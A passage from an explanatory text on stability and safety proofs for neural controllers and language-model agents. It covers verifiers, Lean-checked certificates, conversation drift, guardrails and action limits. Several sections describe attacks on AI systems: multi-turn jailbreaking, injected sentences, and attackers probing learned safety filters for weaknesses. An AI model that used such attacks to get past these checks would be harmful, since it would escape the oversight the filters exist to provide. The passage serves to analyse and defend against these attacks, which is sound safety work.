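| 50 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 3.75 |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 |

If the policy's action at 50 m is to coast, the filter brakes at 3.75 m/s² instead, but it changes nothing when the policy is already braking at 4.5 m/s². Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so every safe state has a permitted action.

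The filter needs no information about how the policy works, so it can also protect a car whose policy an attacker has fooled. But it needs an accurate distance measurement. If that measurement comes from the same camera input that fooled the policy, the filter may not brake at all. The filter also relies on the car braking as hard as assumed. On a wet road where the car can only brake at 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 67 m. At a distance of 50 m, the filter would calculate that the car had 10 m to spare when it actually needed 17 m more.

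### Finding a certificate for a neural controller

For the vehicle, $x^2$ was an obvious choice. Finding a Lyapunov function for a neural controller is much harder, so researchers usually train one together with the controller. Chang and colleagues did this with a *learner* and a *falsifier*. The learner adjusts both functions to reduce

$$\text{average of } \big[\max(0, -V(x)) + \max(0, \dot V(x))\big] + V(0)^2$$

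over a sample of states, with the equilibrium at 0. This is zero when the sample contains no violation of the Lyapunov conditions. The controller starts out as a standard linear one, because training from random values rarely works.

The falsifier then looks for a violation anywhere in the region. It uses dReal, a program that searches for solutions to formulas about real numbers. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so it may return a state that only nearly violates the conditions, but if it finds no solution, none exists. Each state it finds is added to the training data, and the process stops when it finds no more. Chang and colleagues applied the method to tasks such as landing a drone and steering a vehicle along a path, and reported much larger certified regions than older methods achieved.

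At least one of these results had a flaw. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the published code for path following used a controller that always steers straight ahead when the vehicle is exactly on its path. Staying on this path requires some steering, so the path was not an equilibrium of the loop and the guarantee did not hold.

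*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used a different solver and extended the approach to simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors). Most recent work uses a faster method, which calculates bounds on how $V$ can change over a whole block of states. In the limited-steering example, suppose a verifier has to show that $V = x^2$ falls for every $x$ between 0.4 and 1.8 m. The next deviation is at most $1.05 \times 1.8 - 0.1 = 1.79$ m, so $V$ is at least 0.16 before the step and at most 3.20 after it. These bounds do not rule out a rise, so the verifier splits the block into smaller ones. For $x$ between 1 and 1.02 m, $V$ is at least 1 before the step and at most 0.94 after it, so it must fall. The verifier keeps splitting blocks until they all pass, it finds a violation, or it runs out of time.

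*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple intervals like these often give useless bounds over large regions, and tightens the bounds using limits on the network's curvature. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead bounds the whole expression between linear functions of the state, and can process tens of thousands of blocks at once on a graphics processor.

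Splitting cannot extend the proof all the way to the equilibrium. In the example, the upper end of a block must be less than 1.25 times its lower end, so no finite number of blocks reaches zero. Many proofs therefore leave out a small area around the equilibrium. Such a proof does not establish asymptotic stability, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) acknowledge in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Li and colleagues (2025) instead leave out a small sublevel set of $V$ and prove that every run starting in the certified region enters this set and stays there. That is enough for most practical purposes if the set is small.

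### Larger regions and more state variables

Early methods required $V$ to fall throughout a box of states and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is needlessly strict. It requires that, at each state in the box, either $V$ is at least $\rho$, which puts the state outside the certified region, or $V$ falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box. For the vehicle with limited steering and a box of 3 m to each side, the older test fails because $V$ rises at states beyond 2 m, but the new one can still certify the region up to 1.8 m.

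Yang and colleagues also looked for counterexamples with a quick gradient search during training, and used the slower verifier only afterwards. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six. They also certified a quadrotor whose state had to be estimated from six simulated lidar distances. A second neural network made the estimate, so the proof also had to cover estimation errors, and it took 8.9 hours.

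In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) made the verifier's bounds part of the training objective, which makes the trained networks easier to verify. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, verification for the planar quadrotor was five times faster than after training on counterexamples alone.

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues enlarged the regions by choosing training states from both sides of the estimated boundary and expanding the training box to include all states that successful runs pass through. The table compares their average results with the results of the best earlier method they tested. Each size is a volume in the units of that system's state variables, so sizes can be compared only within a row.

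| System | State variables | Best earlier region | New region | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof, 4 seconds |
| Path tracking with a wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof, 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof, 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | No counterexample found |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | All sampled runs converged |

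dReal took 25 minutes for the same pendulum and returned no result for the cart. The largest improvement in the table is for the planar quadrotor, but it is unproved. Li and colleagues proved only that runs never leave a smaller set around the equilibrium, and that proof took 58 hours. For the quadrotor in three dimensions, more than a million sampled runs all converged, but a longer search often still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions.

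Ledesma Martin and Pauli represent $V$ with neural networks that are positive away from the equilibrium by design, so the verifier only has to check that $V$ falls. After certifying a box, they check successive rings around it without retraining. On a pendulum, their best type of network certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic function. On a path-tracking task, the quadratic function did better, with 56 to the network's 24. Each attempt had a 15-minute limit, but both systems have only two state variables and the controllers have only 177 parameters.

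### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

A verifier can contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program had skipped parts of the region it was supposed to check for a six-variable aircraft model, and the corrected version failed on that system. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce this risk. In Lean, a small core program checks every step of a proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the much larger software that produced the proof.

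Doll and Shames used Lean to build a library of control theory that includes Lyapunov's theorem and the small-gain theorem. Their version of Lyapunov's theorem covers continuous motion, step-by-step systems and mixtures of the two. It does not require the state to change smoothly, which is useful for machines that switch between modes. However, Lean's mathematical library has no general theorem that the solutions of differential equations exist for all time, so a complete proof about the equilibrium of such an equation is not yet possible.

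Lean also cannot check whether a definition matches what it is meant to describe. In the path-following example, a valid proof about the wrong steering formula would have been just as misleading.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for certificates. A language model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function and, if necessary, a controller. Solvers like dReal check the conditions, and the model tries to write a Lean proof for any they cannot settle. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which can make at most five proposals.

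In one of their examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

$$h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 ,$$

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The starting states lie inside this circle and the forbidden disc lies outside it, so it remains to show that $h$ rises everywhere on the circle. The formula for its rate of change contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. On its third attempt, the model produced a valid Lean proof that the rate is at least 0.3.

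*LLM2Cert* found complete certificates for 81 of 105 test problems. It found 57 using only solvers and 60 using only Lean. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools on the 51 problems that at least one of the tools supported. The tools certified 19 by their own standards, which often leave out the area around the equilibrium or accept a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions, while *LLM2Cert* certified 40 of the 51 problems.

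Solvers settled 85 per cent of the conditions in the 81 certificates, so most of the evidence still depends on the solvers being correct. The controllers are also short formulas, which are much easier to reason about than neural networks.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these proofs rely on equations that describe the machine. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, trained one network to learn an unknown system's behaviour and another to find the controller and Lyapunov function. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) likewise replaces the physics of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network, which makes verification easier. A proof about such a model applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the difference between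 the two and treats it as a disturbance.

Control loops with cameras are especially hard to verify, because the proof needs a formula for the image that the camera would record in every state, including the lighting, the background and other road users. Six lidar distances above flat ground can be calculated with simple geometry, but Yang and colleagues left images and detailed three-dimensional scans to future work. None of these certificates covers a driving system or a robot that acts on camera images.

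The certified regions also tend to be small. For the pole on a cart, the enlarged region was still less than 1 per cent of the box used in training. A controller may still work outside its certified region. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height had a larger region of attraction than the theory guaranteed. But a user who relies on the proof has to keep the machine inside the certified region, or have a fallback such as an emergency stop for when it leaves.

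Finally, a proof doesn't cover disturbances larger than those it assumes. The lidar quadrotor's certificate covers uncertainty about the starting state but not errors in the readings, so it doesn't apply when an attacker alters a reading. The theorem for bounded disturbances can cover such errors if their size has a known limit. A defence on the inputs could guarantee such a limit, but randomised smoothing does so only for alterations up to a fixed magnitude, which a printed patch can easily exceed.

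## Applying stability conditions to language-model agents

A stability proof for a drone starts from quantities such as position, speed and tilt. An email assistant has a conversation, a mailbox and some saved notes, and there is no obvious way to measure how far these are from where they should be. Applying such proofs to an agent requires defining its state, the distance between two states, and how to compare the sizes of disturbances.

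### State, distance and disturbance in text

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For the email assistant, that means the conversation so far, its notes, the mailbox and files, and the point its control software has reached. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite control program with explicit memory and a component that behaves randomly, such as a language model. The memory can be a buffer of limited length, a stack of calls, or external storage that the agent reads and writes.

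An agent with only a limited buffer has a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. A buffer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4699}$ possible contents.

Distance is harder to define. Lyapunov proofs for neural controllers work because nearby states have similar futures, so a verifier can check a whole block of them at once. Measuring distance by the number of changed words doesn't preserve this property, since removing "not" from "do not send the code to anyone" changes one word and reverses the instruction. Developers often convert text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts on similar subjects close together, but it would probably place the two versions of that instruction close together too.

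A stability proof can avoid measuring text, because any suitable number that keeps falling can serve as a Lyapunov function. Suppose the assistant has 20 unread emails, deals with one at each step and receives no new ones. The number of emails left falls to zero, which proves that the assistant will finish. The same proof would hold if the assistant dealt with each email by forwarding it to a stranger.

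Disturbances are as hard to measure as distances. Input-to-state stability bounds a disturbance's effect in terms of its size, but length is a poor measure of size for text, because one injected sentence can do more harm than 10,000 irrelevant words. A tester could instead measure a disturbance by how much it changes the agent's actions. But to bound that change, the tester would need to know how the agent responds to every possible text, which is what the stability proof was supposed to establish.

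### Conversations that drift

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre and colleagues (2025) measured distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of a reference model that keeps to the original goal. They calculated it at each turn of a conversation and described its changes as a random process with a pull back towards lower values. In rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, the divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminding the model of its goal reduced it.

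The one-number model of a vehicle behaves in the same way when $a$ is below 1. If each turn keeps 80 per cent of the existing divergence and adds 0.1, the divergence approaches $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. Some errors persist instead of fading. In Serval's counting experiment, the small model carried a false count forward for at least 20 steps unless it received the true count.

A low divergence is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of making a harmful tool call, and the chance rises to one in a thousand after a long conversation. The harmful call is now a thousand times more likely, but if nothing else has changed, the divergence at that step is only about 0.006. Averaged over hundreds of ordinary words, it would be too small to notice.

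Barrier functions suit rare harm better because they separate safe states from unsafe ones instead of measuring typical behaviour. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies them to conversations in which a user leads a model step by step towards a forbidden answer. The system represents the conversation as a state, learns how that state changes from turn to turn, and uses a neural network as the barrier function. It filters out a message that would take the conversation outside the set the network classifies as safe, so it can react to danger that develops over several turns.

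For a car approaching an obstacle, the barrier function came from a formula for braking distance. For a conversation, both the barrier function and the rule for how the conversation develops are learned from examples, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those two learned models. An attacker can look for messages on which the models are wrong, as attackers have done with other classifiers.

Filtering out a message is not always safe either. A car in the middle of a junction, for example, cannot safely just stop. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya et al., 2025) trained guardrails that predict where an agent's actions will lead and replace risky actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrails helped language-model agents avoid collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance. These guardrails are learned too, but collisions and bankruptcy are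 much easier to define than an unsafe conversation.

### How often an agent may change strategy

If a language-model agent operates a machine, the quantity that has to settle can be physical, so there is no need to measure distances between texts. Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse this case and distinguish five levels of authority that an agent may have while the machine is running. At the first level, the control law is fixed. At the second, the agent adjusts the controller's parameters, and at the third it chooses between control strategies. At the fourth, it can rearrange the control architecture, and at the fifth it can create new architectures and objectives.

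Their first theorem covers an agent that adjusts parameters and switches between strategies. Each strategy must be stable by itself, with a Lyapunov function $V$ that falls at a relative rate of at least $\gamma$ while the parameters stay fixed. Adjusting the parameters can slow this fall. If $\rho$ is the maximum speed of adjustment and $L$ measures how sensitive $V$ is to it, the rate of decline is still at least $\gamma - L\rho$. Switching to another strategy also means switching to its Lyapunov function, whose value may be up to $\nu$ times higher. The machine settles if $\gamma > L\rho$ and the average time between switches, $\tau$, satisfies

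$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L\rho} .$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and a switch can double $V$, so $\nu = 2$. If $L\rho = 0.3$, then $V$ falls at a rate of 0.7 per second and takes about 1 second to undo a doubling. If $L\rho = 0.8$, it takes about 3.5 seconds. At $L\rho = 1$ the theorem gives no guarantee, however rarely the agent switches. An agent that adjusts its parameters quickly therefore has to change strategy less often. Always choosing the strategy that looks best at the moment can make the machine unstable, even if every strategy is stable by itself.

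Delays reduce the margin in a similar way. For an agent that switches but does not adjust parameters, Eslami and Yu replace $L\rho$ with $\beta\bar\tau$, where $\bar\tau$ is the longest total delay and $\beta$ measures how harmful the delay is. With $\beta = 2.5$, the value in their simulations, and the same $\gamma$ and $\nu$, a delay of 0.2 seconds raises the minimum time between switches from 0.7 to 1.4 seconds. A delay of 0.4 seconds removes the guarantee. A language model that reasons or calls a tool before answering can easily take longer, so it cannot be part of such a fast loop.

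To prevent rapid switching, Eslami and Yu suggest *hysteresis*. The agent switches to one strategy when a score rises above $h$ and to the other when it falls below $-h$. If the score can change by at most $M$ per second, at least $2h/M$ seconds must pass between switches. With $M = 0.5$, keeping switches at least 3.5 seconds apart requires $h$ to be at least 0.875. This works for a score that changes smoothly, but a language model's score may jump from favouring one strategy to favouring the other between consecutive answers. For such an agent, a timer that blocks early switches would be more dependable.

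Applying the theorem to a language model requires values for $L$, $\gamma$ and $\nu$. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these may be hard to obtain, and that their framework does not model an agent that misunderstands what it reads. Nobody has a suitable $V$ for an email assistant, so in that case the theorem is at most a reason to be wary of frequent changes of plan.

### A theorem with conflicting conditions

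Eslami and Yu's second, more ambitious theorem combines parameter adjustments, design changes, delays, switches and rearrangements in one *stability budget*, where each uses up part of $\gamma$. By the theorem, if the total stays below $\gamma$, the machine's state, the agent's memory, the parameters and the design variables all converge to zero.

However, two of its conditions conflict. Write $z$ for the machine's state and the agent's memory, and $\theta$ for the parameters, leaving out the design variables for simplicity. The first condition is that

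$$V \ge \alpha\,\big(\|z\|^2 + \|\theta\|^2\big)$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The second is that $V$ falls at a relative rate of at least $\gamma$ when the parameters are frozen. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a single parameter frozen at 0.3. By the first condition, $V$ can never be less than 0.09. By the second, it must fall towards zero. Both conditions can hold only if the parameter is always zero, and the same is true of the design variables. The theorem therefore does not apply to any agent that actually adjusts its parameters or design.

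The first theorem avoids this problem because its $V$ is zero whenever the machine has settled, whatever the parameters are. The second could probably avoid it too if its conclusion were only that the machine settles and the parameters stay within limits. For an agent with a useful memory, that would also be a more sensible conclusion than that the memory converges to zero.

The simulations are not much help. The system settled in a run with 0.217 of the budget to spare and diverged in one that exceeded the budget by 4.662. But in the runs' equations, the adjusted parameter has no effect on the machine's state, so the runs could not show what adjusting it does. In another test, with no delay, the shortest safe time between switches was close to the predicted 1.30 seconds, but this may be a coincidence. The prediction takes $\gamma = 0.609$ per second from the slower of two strategies but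 ignores a delayed feedback term, which is still present when the delay is zero. With that term included, the strategy settles at a rate of only about 0.1 per second.

### The language model as a slow supervisor

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in machines, communication networks and groups of robots. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that occasionally changes the targets, limits or settings of a conventional controller. The controller has proven stability and adjusts the machine many times a second.

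*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control* (2026) tested agents based on a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as operators of a dairy barn's ventilation. The agents acted every five minutes over a four-day scenario and gave written reasons for their actions. A language model would be too slow to balance a drone, but the delay matters little when it has five minutes to respond.

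Du and Chan match the language model's faults to ones that control engineers already know from unreliable networks. A slow answer is a delay, and a failed request is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. The model's limited choice of output values is a form of rounding. A hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, is a disturbance. If the correct setting is $\theta^*$ and the model gives $\theta^* + \delta$, then the resulting error in the controller's action $u$ satisfies

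$$\|\Delta u\| \le L_\kappa \|\delta\| ,$$

where $L_\kappa$ is the most by which the controller can amplify an error in its settings. If the loop with the correct settings is input-to-state stable and $\delta$ is bounded, the machine stays within a bound that grows with the model's error and with the time between its answers. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system needs its own proof.

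The vehicle model shows both its strength and its weakness. Suppose the steering removes a fifth of the distance to a target position at each step, and the language model chooses the target. If the target is wrong by 0.2 m, the vehicle ends up 0.2 m from its proper path, and if it is wrong by 3 m, the vehicle settles in the next lane. The controller is stable in both cases and steers correctly to the target it was given.

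Du and Chan also allow for a bound on $\delta$ that holds only with a certain probability, but the guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. The four-day barn scenario allows 1,152 decisions at five-minute intervals. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one did so would be 68 per cent.

They also classify systems by how closely the language model is involved in control. The table gives one of their examples for each type.

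| Role of the language model | Example | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Writes something that engineers check before use | LLM4PLC, which writes code for industrial controllers | Proof by conventional methods |
| Supervises a running controller | SayCan, which proposes robot skills and filters them by feasibility | Checks during operation |
| Chooses movements directly | RT-2, which turns images and instructions into robot actions | Essentially none |

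The guarantee in the middle row can be weaker than it sounds. SayCan's filter is a learned estimate of which skills are feasible, so it can be wrong. The *safety chip*, another system in the survey, translates a user's rules into temporal logic and blocks any action that would break them. Its checks do not rely on the language model's judgement, but someone still has to write the right rules.

A supervisor can also change the connections within a group of robots. In the simplest model of robots agreeing on a common value, such as a direction, each robot moves towards its neighbours' values. They agree faster when the network's *algebraic connectivity* is higher. For three robots, this is 3 if all are connected to each other, 1 if they form a chain, and 0 if one is cut off, so that the group may never agree. An ordinary program could calculate this number before accepting the language model's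 proposed change. Du and Chan found that researchers almost never prove that groups coordinated by language models will remain stable.

Stability proofs are nearly absent from the rest of the field too. Du and Chan say the main reason is that nobody can reliably bound the model's errors. A language model may be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities are not a reliable measure of its error rate. *Conformal prediction* is a partial remedy. It uses past cases to set a confidence threshold below which the model must ask for help. This guarantees a chosen success rate if new cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker can make sure they don't.

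### A certificate for a fixed list of actions

In *Stable Agentic Control*, Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026) limit what a language model can choose, so that they do not need to bound its errors. Their agents configure the software that monitors a company's computers for intrusions and blocks suspicious activity. Ordinary programs do the calculations, such as predicting the attacker's best response and updating the estimate of what the attacker has done. The language model selects actions from a finite catalogue, which the interface to the tools enforces.

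The underlying problem is a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender moves first and the attacker then chooses the best reply. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) uses this kind of game with an *attack graph*, a map of the steps an intruder could take to reach a target. The defender's risk is the chance of success along the attacker's best path. Suppose one path has two independent steps with success rates of 80 and 50 per cent, and another has two independent steps with rates of 60 and 50 per cent. The first path succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, so the risk is 40 per cent. Halving the success rate of one step on the first path cuts that path's success rate to 20 per cent, but the risk falls only to 30 per cent because the attacker switches to the second path.

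A finite catalogue makes stability much easier to prove. If the system accepts only changes that reduce the attacker's expected payoff, that payoff behaves like a Lyapunov function. Because there are finitely many configurations, the system must eventually stop changing, though it may not reach the best one.

Prinos and colleagues prove more than this. Their certificate covers whether the defender can steer the system and infer its state from incomplete sensor data, and whether the system remains input-to-state stable against an intelligent attacker. Lean checked the proof, which contains no steps marked as unproved. The researchers report that the claims also held with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real companies.

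In a test on recorded data from both attackers and defenders, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 59 per cent compared with a fixed greedy procedure. The attacker's expected payoff was the same in all 40 runs, across four settings of the model's randomness. An agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with worse defences, but in another 40 runs it never went outside the catalogue.

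The stability guarantee comes almost entirely from the catalogue and the tools. Prinos and colleagues extend the certificate to any controller that chooses from the catalogue, so it would cover one that picked actions at random. The language model can affect how good the final defence is, but the 59 per cent also reflects help from the calculating tools. A comparison with a conventional search through the same catalogue would show how much the model adds.

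Horizon3 (2026), a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, announced that the system never proposed an action outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments. Because the interface enforces the catalogue, this is evidence that the software works as designed, not that the models are safe without it. The company also says that every policy change improved the defence on all the real attack graphs, and that the system reached a strong configuration in about three rounds on average.

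"Improved" here refers to the attacker's payoff in the model of the network. If the graph leaves out a route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, lowering the calculated risk from 40 to 30 per cent makes no difference to an attacker who knows that route. *Structured but Fragile* likewise limits "optimal" to the graph and parameters it assumes. A stricter policy might also block programs that employees need, and the attacker's payoff does not measure that harm. Checking the proof in Lean cannot reveal such omissions.

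### One rare error with no bound

A guarantee based on typical errors can fail because of a single action. For the vehicle with $a = 0.8$, the function $V = x^2$ satisfies $V(x(t+1)) \le 0.8\,V(x(t)) + 5\,e(t)^2$, so the long-run average of $V$ is at most 25 times the average of $e^2$. If errors are at most 0.1 m, the root-mean-square deviation is therefore at most 0.5 m. If one step in 10,000 instead has an error of 100 m, this bound rises to about 5 m, even though the other 9,999 errors are unchanged.

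Even this calculation is optimistic for an agent that can take irreversible actions. It assumes that the vehicle recovers from the 100 m error at its normal rate, but an assistant that has deleted a mailbox or sent out a security code may be unable to recover. If nobody can say how much damage the worst action would do, a low probability of that action does not usefully limit the expected damage.

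Designers can address this by bounding the action instead of the model's error. In the steering example, software could reject any target more than 0.3 m from the proper path. A vehicle that starts within 0.3 m of the path would then stay within that distance, whatever the language model wrote. Du and Chan make the same argument for safety filters, which limit the effect of an error regardless of its cause. Permissions and spending limits can similarly bound the actions of text-based agents. An assistant that can make at most ten payments a day, of no more than £50 each, cannot lose more than £500 a day through payments, even if an attacker controls it completely.

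This answers the mathematical objection, but the bound may still be too high to be useful. If the catalogue includes deleting the mailbox, the worst case is the loss of the mailbox. Removing that action, or requiring the user's approval for it, lowers the bound but makes the assistant less useful. The harm depends largely on whether the action can be undone. If the assistant moves emails to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, it can still tidy up, and the user has time to notice a mistake.

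The limits also have to cover combinations of actions, such as the two permitted steps in the earlier example of a supplier's false address. CaMeL records where each value came from, which could help if a rule required the user to confirm any address that came from an email. A cap on total spending needs a count that the agent cannot alter, such as the bank's own record of payments.
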